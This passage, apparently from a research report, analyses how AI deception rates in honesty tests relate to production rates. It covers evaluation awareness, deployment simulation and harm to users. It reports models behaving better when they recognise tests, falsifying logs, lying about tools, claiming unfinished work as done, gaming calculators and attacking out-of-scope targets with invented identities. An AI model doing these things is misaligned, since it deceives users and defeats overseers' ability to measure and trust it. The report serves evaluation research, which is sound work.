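Researchers can get around this problem by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested and measuring how its behavior changes. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3 in their 2025 study of training against scheming. Making o3 more aware that it was in an alignment test reduced its covert behavior, and making it less aware increased it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) cites that result as causal evidence that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected o3's behavior.

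Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening features of its internal activity, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes how the model then misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute also concluded that stated awareness of being tested makes newer open models look safer than they are.

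Other models can respond in the opposite way. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located internal activity associated with test awareness in three open models and edited the models to strengthen or weaken it. They then gave the models harmful tasks, such as writing disinformation. The table shows how often each model carried out tasks with realistic details.

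| Model | Unedited | More aware | Less aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

As expected, Qwen3 complied with harmful requests twice as often when it was less aware of being tested. The other two models complied more when they were more aware, perhaps because they thought the task was an exercise with no real victims. Even without editing, all three models carried out harmful tasks nearly twice as often when the details were plainly made up, such as an address at example.com. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change on two other sets of harmful requests.

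Abdelnabi and Salem found that making QwQ-32B less aware of being tested reduced its harmful compliance, but a later experiment on the same model got the opposite result. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being tested. QwQ almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. The two studies used different methods and mostly different prompts, which may be why they disagree.

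Feng and colleagues also found a flaw that could affect any experiment of this kind. Part of what looks like an effect of awareness may come from damaging the model's ability to refuse. The loss of the model's written remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half came from losing the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, since some neurons promoted words like "test" and others promoted words like "refuse".

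A simpler method is to tell the model whether it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model that had learned to produce a marker in evaluations. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to close to zero. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

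Most of these experiments measured refusals or harmful compliance. The o3 study comes closest to measuring deception, and it supports the view that models are more honest when they know they are being tested. But the results for QwQ and Distill-Qwen suggest that this may not hold for every model or test.

### Which way awareness moves the test rate

If awareness of being tested makes a model more honest, it lowers the deception rate in tests. It therefore can't explain why tests show more deception than production does, and the gap may be even larger without it. GPT-5.2 deceived in 25.6% of impossible coding tasks, 16 times its production rate. If it recognized 30% of those runs as honesty tests and was honest in all of them, its rate in the other runs would be 36.6%, or 23 times the production rate.

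Test awareness can distort a measured deception rate most when that rate is low. GPT-5.2's rate on the missing-image test was 88.8%, so its rate when it doesn't recognize a test could be at most 11.2 points higher. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's research task. If Astra recognized half of the 10,000 runs as tests and was honest in them, its rate in the rest would still be very low, at 0.34%. But if it recognized 99% of them and was honest in those, its rate in the remaining 100 runs would be 17%.

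Nobody knows how often Astra recognized the test without saying so. OpenAI reports that across Apollo's scenarios, Astra stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concludes little from Astra's low rates of misbehavior because of these figures and because testing lasted only three days. A high rate of falsification would still have been informative.

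A difference in awareness can also distort a comparison between two models. When OpenAI replayed its internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of Astra's better behavior could therefore have come from recognizing the replay. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task where either model showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Stated awareness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

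Awareness of being tested could also raise the deception rate on a test, if a model takes an artificial task for a puzzle that demands some answer. Guessing carries no penalty on most exams, and a question about a chart that must be answered with only an integer looks a lot like an exam question. A model might supply a number there but tell a real user that the chart is missing. This could partly explain why strict formatting raised GPT-5.2's deception rate on the missing-image test by 35 points, although OpenAI's explanation, that the model put the format first, doesn't require any awareness.

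The effect may depend on what the model believes the test is for. A model has a reason to admit failure if it suspects an honesty test, but to produce an answer if it suspects a test of skill. It can also guess wrong about how it should behave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might correctly identify an alignment test but conclude that it should follow every instruction, when it should refuse the dangerous ones.

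OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model attacked targets outside the challenges, in some cases inventing identities to deceive software developers. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

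If the puzzle explanation is right, the limits calculated earlier for missing-image questions are too low. Those calculations applied GPT-5.2's test deception rate of 88.8% to real users, which capped such questions at 1.8% of traffic. If the real rate were 30%, the cap would be 5.3%.

### How the wording of a scenario moves the rate

In Apollo's Log Falsification test, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organization down. GPT-5 deceived more often in this test when its instructions said that nothing but its goal mattered. Apollo also gave both wordings of the instructions to o3 and to another version of GPT-5.

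| | Plain goal | Strong goal |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 21% |
| GPT-5, helpful-only version | 93% | 99% |

With the strong goal, GPT-5 typically reasoned that the goal overrode its default policy of honesty, and in 18% of runs it also repeated the false value when the auditor questioned it. With the plain goal, it tended to invent justifications. In one run it reported the temperature of a backup refrigerator that didn't exist.

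The stronger wording hardly affected o3, so the size of the effect depends on the model. This test alone would also be misleading about which model deceives more, because averaged over Apollo's 24 scenarios, o3 acted deceptively in 5.12% of runs and GPT-5 in 2.46%.

Wording can reduce misbehavior too. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the UK institute's instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. For a company, the most relevant rate is the one measured with instructions most like its own. Few ChatGPT users tell the model that nothing else matters, but a business might write something similar in the instructions for an automated agent.

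The same edits can change how easily a model recognizes the test, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, and disappeared when the researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared two versions of one o3 scenario, one where a high score would block the model's deployment and one where a low score would. During training, reasoning about evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to underperform.

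### The missing measurements

Williams and colleagues did not include the missing-image or broken-tool tests in their June study, though these tests account for many of the largest gaps between test and production rates. No one has published figures on how often GPT-5.2 recognizes them as tests or changes its behavior as a result.

The closest evidence comes from Apollo's impossible coding task, in which a model may falsely claim to have fixed a software problem. The released version of o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 58.3% of runs, such as whether hidden tests would check its code. GPT-5 rarely mentioned an alignment test on this task. These results suggest that models may treat impossible coding tasks more as tests of skill than of honesty, which would favor the puzzle explanation. But they come from two different models and from Apollo's version of the task.

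OpenAI could fill much of this gap by running its existing awareness monitors on the saved transcripts of its honesty tests. It could also repeat the tests with a line saying that the request is not part of an evaluation, or compare them with real conversations in which a user forgot an attachment. For now, the missing-image rate of 88.8% is an uncertain guide to what GPT-5.2 does when a real user forgets an attachment. The real rate could be far lower, but at most about 11 points higher.

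## Checking which figure forecasts a new model's behavior

Nobody can measure a model's deception rate in production before its release. To forecast it, someone can look at the model's honesty tests, assume it will behave like the last model, or use deployment simulation, in which the new model writes replies to real conversations. OpenAI compared simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's later behavior in ChatGPT. The simulation was good at detecting large changes, but overall it was no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. Much less is known about how well honesty tests forecast deception, because OpenAI left them out of that comparison.

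### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. One might be the third message in a conversation about a holiday budget, asking the model to look up the exchange rate and redo the total.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
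3. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
5. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and label the replies. The share flagged is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same grader on a sample of the model's real replies and compare.

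The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over several messages. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories: eight kinds of deception, eleven kinds of disallowed content, and statements by the model that it was being tested. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

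GPT-5.4 was a stricter test. The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the final forecasts were blind to the results but not made entirely before release. The outcomes come from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after release.

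### The deception forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows flags per 100,000 replies. The last column shows whether the simulated forecast or GPT-5.2's old rate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Old rate |
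| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Old rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Claimed real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Claimed background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Forecast |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The best result was for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

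The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong. The forecast for fabricated facts also got the direction wrong, implying that the rate would fall by half when it rose by a fifth.

Four of the eight rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5: lying about tools, needless confirmation, claimed background work and calculator hacking. The simulation forecast the first three more accurately than the old rate did. The old rate was more accurate for all four categories that changed less, partly because an old rate is already a good forecast when little has changed.

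Before release, though, a developer has only the forecast and can't know which rates will change. The simulation forecast that the rates in five deception categories would change by at least a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2's production rates. Lying about tools and needless confirmation changed about as much as forecast or more. Claimed real-world experience fell, but by much less than forecast. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose, although the simulation had forecast a fall. For deception, then, a large forecast change was a reason to investigate but not a reliable prediction.

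The forecast total was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. The eight forecasts add up to 997 flags per 100,000 replies. The actual total was 1,131, and the total for GPT-5.2 was 954. The forecast for concealed uncertainty was too high, which offset almost half of the shortfall in the forecast for fabricated facts. A developer that published only the total would hide errors like these.

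### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories. The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of flags would be if the forecast were right, then averaged the scores. On that measure, the simulation did slightly worse than the old rate, so the test doesn't support the hypothesis that simulation is better (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release didn't significantly beat the old rate either (p = 0.64), nor did the improved forecasts before the team corrected its data (p = 0.20).

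This score gives common behaviors more weight, so a few kinds of deception largely determined the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools but lost slightly more on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking was the third-largest contributor. The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

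That gap comes from only two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. In extremism, no model failed any challenging prompt, so the prompts predicted no change all three times. Excluding those three ties, the simulation got nine of ten directions right and the challenging prompts got seven. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance: the simulation got eight of 14 right and the challenging prompts got nine.

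To forecast a rate from the challenging prompts, the team needed a way to convert test results into production rates. For each category it fitted the equation

log(production rate) = a × log(failure rate on the prompts) + b

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's failure rate. With two unknowns and only three models, such a fit can easily go wrong. In non-violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts, and the equation predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

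The simulation came closer than this equation in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, which would normally count as significant. Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmatory because they found and fixed an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The fix made those estimates more accurate and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

The most impressive statistic, a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, is harder to interpret because some categories are a hundred times more common than others. Any method that reflects which ones are common will score well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as forecasts.

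### Why some forecasts missed

A simulated forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed since the developer collected the conversations, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the environment the model works in, such as its search tool.

To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own production conversations. The model and requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the replay or chance. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which shows the effect of changed requests.

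The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changed requests can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the replay.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had run the model through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Live tools are a harder problem, because a web search in a replay may not return what it would have returned in the original conversation. This matters because several categories of deception depend on what a tool did.

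The errors found here come from the replay, which a developer can improve, so they are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what people ask, which it can't control. OpenAI reports that the method's median error was a factor of 1.5, and it expects better replays to reduce the largest errors.

Simulating both the old and the new model can also help. If a replay produces half as many fabricated facts as real use for both models, both rates are too low but the ratio between them is right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this approach to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT traffic, its rates of misaligned behavior were off by a median factor of 1.5. The forecast 10% drop in concealed uncertainty is much smaller than that error, so it is believable only if the replay distorts both models' rates almost equally.

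OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol. This is only modest reassurance because the forecast of this behavior for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, although OpenAI has considerably changed the simulation since then. Those changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly comparing its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. A developer that keeps improving its method needs to preserve the old version long enough to check its forecasts.

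### How well honesty tests forecast deception

The comparison with challenging prompts covers only disallowed content, and its prompts came from real conversations, so it doesn't show how well honesty tests forecast deception in production. A test built around deleted charts or broken tools could do better or worse. OpenAI published no impossible-task results for GPT-5.4 to compare with the production rates.

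The most direct evidence comes from the two model changes for which OpenAI published both figures in the same system card. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the honesty test results correctly indicated that deception would fall in production. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, only the results on the challenging prompts clearly indicated this.

Fitting an equation like the one for disallowed content wouldn't help much. Across the four models, the correlation between test and production rates on a logarithmic scale is about 0.1 for coding and 0.3 for browsing. These results give no basis for converting a test rate into a production rate, though four models are far too few to establish that the tests have no predictive value.

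Constructed tests also can't forecast a kind of deception that nobody has thought to test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. That result is encouraging, but it is a single case and the behavior was fairly common. They also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new type of misalignment. They calculate that this search would have detected any type that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming it never misses a type with ten or more examples in the sample.

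A fixed test can forecast behavior in production well when it resembles ordinary use, as OpenAI's sycophancy test for GPT-5 did. Sycophancy fell 64% on that test (2.8-fold) and 69% and 75% in real traffic (3.2-fold and 4-fold). But the missing-image test greatly overstated how much deception fell from o3 to GPT-5.

A model can flatter a user in almost any conversation, so a modest sample of ordinary requests is enough to measure flattery. It can bluff about a missing chart only in the few conversations where a chart is missing. That difference may explain why the sycophancy test forecast behavior so well, but the result comes from only one model change, and the production figures were preliminary.

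### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can replay public conversations but not a developer's private ones. OpenAI's studies took their public conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Across all the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, their estimates differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat and 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

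That is surprisingly close for conversations two to three years old. About two-thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Individual estimates can be much worse than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger study, which added o3 and GPT-5, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If the estimate is 20 flags per 100,000, the production rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220.

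The errors were largest for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Errors in these categories averaged about 37 times the size of those in the others. A few very large errors probably inflate that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6.

All six are types of deception: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, false promises of background work, and calculator hacking. They account for about 90% of the deception flags in GPT-5.2's production traffic. WildChat is therefore weakest on the behavior that matters most for a deception rate. But it produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, so it can sometimes reveal a fault specific to one model.

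### Ranking models with a synthetic audit

A method that gets the rates wrong can still rank models correctly, which may be enough for someone choosing between them. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with 15 models from four developers. Each model replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained misaligned behavior. They gave the judge no list of categories because developers define misaligned behavior differently.

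The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to look for serious misbehavior, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical order. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This is striking because the prompts have so little in common. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations:

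- WildChat may pick up a general tendency toward safe behavior that also applies in high-stakes situations. Ordinary conversations would then reveal something about rare, serious misbehavior.
- Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, making up facts or handling uncertainty badly. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality.

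They don't know which explanation is right. The second assumes less, because common faults can easily dominate a single score even if the test targets rare ones. Comparing the rankings on Petri's deception scenarios alone would help settle this. Release dates may also contribute to the agreement, since both methods show similar trends over time. If newer models generally do better on both, the rankings will partly agree even if the methods measure different things.

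The judge could also favor OpenAI's models, which follow the same policies it does. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share this preference.

The results show that artificial prompts can produce much the same ranking of models as ordinary ones, so a test with unrealistic conversations may still be useful for comparing models. They don't validate a deception rate, because both rankings cover misaligned behavior in general, and Sheahan and Carroll had no production data from other developers to compare them with.

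### Replaying coding work

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A single task can involve hundreds of steps in which the agent reads files, runs programs or contacts other services, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

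They checked the realism by showing a third model the real session and the simulated one and asking which was real. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

OpenAI used this method on about 120,000 internal coding sessions to forecast GPT-5.5's behavior. As a check, it also had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions, and the rates were close to those in the real traffic. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Almost all of the misaligned behavior was minor, such as acting as though existing work was its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. Serious misbehavior occurred in 0.01% of replays for both models.

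OpenAI checked the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol by monitoring its employees' real use of the model. The simulation showed more serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size in real use. It gives no figures for the comparison.

OpenAI reports results for the GPT-6 models on both replayed coding work and constructed honesty tests, so the two can be compared directly. The Broken Search Tool results in the table appear to come from an updated version of that test. GPT-5.6 Sol has two values for the flags because OpenAI compared it with each GPT-6 model on a separate set of tasks.

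| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Search Tool | 77.8% | about 5% | 1.6% |
| Replayed coding work, serious flags | 0.131–0.135% | 0.083% | 0.063% |
| Replayed coding work, minor flags | 19.5–19.7% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on the test and in the replays. Both GPT-6 models are clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of Astra and GPT-6 Sol on serious flags is uncertain, because the difference between Astra's 34 and GPT-6 Sol's 42 could easily be chance. The flags cover more than deception, but OpenAI found that deception and concealed uncertainty specifically fell for both GPT-6 models.

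The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is about 49 times Astra's on this version, compared with ten times on the original. OpenAI describes the changes to the test as slight, but when a model's failure rate is close to zero, a difference of a few percentage points can multiply the ratio several times over. The replays showed smaller improvements, which are a much better guide than the factor of 49 to how far misbehavior might fall in OpenAI's own coding work, though they are still forecasts.

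## Judging which figure says more about harm to users

Neither a production rate nor a test rate measures harm, but each supplies part of what someone would need to estimate it. An invented restaurant visit and an invented safety test result each add one reply to the production rate, although the second could do much more harm. Even a perfect forecast of how often a model will deceive therefore wouldn't show how much harm the deception would do.

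### The parts of expected harm

The expected harm from one type of situation is the product of four numbers:

expected harm per request = how often the situation arises × how often the model deceives in it × how often the user believes the reply × what believing it costs

To estimate total harm to users, multiply four numbers for each situation and add up the results: how often the situation arises, how often the model deceives in it, how often users believe the deception, and how much harm follows when they do. A test rate estimates only the second number, for the situation the test imitates. A production rate combines the first two across all traffic. Neither rate measures how often users believe the deception or how much it harms them.

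*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unreliable system does harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice, so it matters whether users believe a model's answers. People can also act on an answer without reading it, for example when they have a program copy it straight into a spreadsheet.

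Two of the categories in GPT-5.2's traffic show how much the harm done by each reply can matter. Suppose a needless request for confirmation always wastes ten seconds of the user's time, while a false claim of finished work fools half of users and wastes half an hour for each of them. In 100,000 replies, OpenAI's monitors flagged 45 needless requests and 256 false claims about work. The needless requests would waste 7.5 minutes and the false claims 64 hours. The false claims were flagged less than six times as often but would waste about 500 times as much time. The times and the share of users fooled are made up, but the real harm per reply probably also differs widely between categories.

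### Harm to the public as a whole

The production rate is the better starting point for deciding how much effort to put into addressing deception across a whole product. At GPT-5.2's published production rate of 1.6%, 100 million replies would include 1.6 million flagged ones. Its test rates, which range from 5.4% to 88.8%, could not show whether the number of flagged replies is closer to 16,000 or 16 million.

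The 1.6 million figure still counts replies that vary widely in seriousness. At the same production rate, the total loss would be 1,600 days if one in a thousand of these replies makes somebody lose a day's work, and 160,000 days if one in ten does.

### Harm to one analyst

Suppose an analyst uses GPT-5.2 to read charts, and one request in 200 is sent without its chart because the upload failed. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer to 54% of OpenAI's missing-image questions when the prompt allowed an explanation. At that rate, missing charts alone would give the analyst a made-up reading in about 0.27% of requests (0.5% × 54%). If the analyst's software requires the answer to be only an integer, the test rate is 88.8%, and made-up readings would occur in about 0.44% of requests.

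The public average can't show this. By the earlier rough estimate, about 0.016% of ChatGPT messages involve missing charts, roughly a thirtieth of the share in this analyst's work, so even a large change in how the model handles them would barely affect the production rate.

The calculation assumes a rate of upload failures and that the model responds to a missing chart in real use as it does in a test. If the model bluffed in only 20% of real cases, the 0.27% would fall to 0.1%. An analyst could replace both assumptions with measurements by checking the upload logs and sending a few dozen requests with the chart left out.

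For this analyst, the two figures can support opposite decisions about upgrading from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. When the model has room to explain its answer, the upgrade would raise made-up readings of missing charts by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.17% to 0.27% of requests. The production rate, however, fell by 6.1 points. If the analyst's other requests resemble the public's, GPT-5.2 would deceive the analyst far less often overall. It would do more harm only if a made-up chart reading were more than about 60 times as harmful as the average deceptive reply. When the model must answer with a bare integer, the threshold is about 22 times because the test rate rose more.

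Those thresholds are plausible. One wrong integer among thousands may reach a client unnoticed, while many deceptive replies in ordinary chat do little harm. But an analyst who has the chart open in another window would probably catch the mistake at once.

### What OpenAI has published about severity

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the deception its monitor looks for is relatively minor and some is more concerning, but it broke the total down only by type. A made-up birthday for an actor and a made-up drug dose would both count as fabricated facts.

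Accounting for severity can change how two models compare. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, total deception across the eight categories rose by 19%, but lying about tools more than tripled. If a lie about a tool does ten times as much harm as any other kind of deception, the total weighted by harm nearly doubled.

OpenAI grades severity in its own staff's coding work. It found 0.01% of replays at severity 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none at severity 4, the top of the scale. Its human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4.

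These results are reassuring about serious misbehavior inside OpenAI, but they are a poor guide to harm among the public. OpenAI treats them as evidence about internal risk more than about safety for outside users. The monitor also grades only the model's final turn, so its grades don't reflect whether an engineer later caught a false test report or shipped the faulty code.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a flag as a sign that an agent's actions need review, so a flag isn't proof of wrongdoing.

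OpenAI has also tried grading severity in ChatGPT-style conversations. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, AI judges scored problems from 0 to 7, and human experts labeled the same problems. GPT-5's scores matched the experts' better than o3's, and o3's better than o1's. OpenAI could apply a similar scale to its production samples, but it has not published an overall deception rate broken down by severity.

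### Whether users notice

Sheahan had the judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then look for anything the model had done to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

Some of the examples show clear harm to users. One user waited several hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, before it replied that it couldn't. Monitors flagged false claims of background work in only 16 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so a type of deception that hardly affects the production rate can still waste much of a user's day. Another user lost data by running a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The macro resulted from a careless guess about an ambiguous request, not deception, and the Model Spec covers many such faults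 besides dishonesty.

The doubling is also weak evidence of how often a violation upsets anyone. If 5% of conversations turn sour, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the sour conversations contain only about a tenth of all violations. The other nine-tenths have no visible effect on the user's mood. Sheahan's judges found some problems that users appeared not to notice.

OpenAI's set of user-flagged conversations has a similar limitation. To measure factual errors that bother people, OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a mistake and has new models answer them. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per reply. The set measures error, not deception, and it can include only mistakes that somebody caught, so it leaves out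 false answers that users believed and acted on.

Experiments suggest that people believe many false answers. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 hard questions with two options each, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

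The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them notice when they were being misled. Users may be harder to fool about their own work, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

The effect of feedback suggests that users are more likely to believe some kinds of deception than others. A programmer who runs the code soon learns that a "fixed" bug is still there, and a user who was promised background work finds out when nothing arrives. But a user may never discover a made-up date in a history essay. Complaints and bad moods will therefore overrepresent the deceptions that users discover.

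Wrong AI answers can mislead experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases where a physician's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer 92% of the time when they judged that none of the AI's cited sources supported its advice, but only 35% of the time when they judged that at least one did. Citations might not account for the whole difference, because physicians who already found the advice convincing may have rated its sources more generously. But an invented search result offers the same kind of reassurance as a citation, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that in earlier studies few people inspected the sources behind an AI's answer.

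Users' confidence in their own judgment does little to protect them. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of respondents said they were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer.

Doubting a reply doesn't always protect users either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied on it most heavily often pasted in whole passages. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway. A user who challenges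 a reply in a chat log may therefore still have been misled.

No published study appears to link either kind of deception rate to measured harm. The experiments measure whether people believe errors that researchers planted or selected, and OpenAI's work on real conversations measures mood and complaints. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that measuring how often users accept wrong outputs should become central to research on language models. For deception, such measurements would show how often users accept deceptive outputs, which is the third number in the product.

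*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), the closest study of real conversations, analyzed logs in which 28.6% of about 210,000 chatbot messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages influenced the user's later ones fit the logs much better than one without that influence. This is evidence that chatbots can affect what people believe outside the laboratory, but a chatbot can endorse a delusion without misrepresenting its own reasoning or actions.

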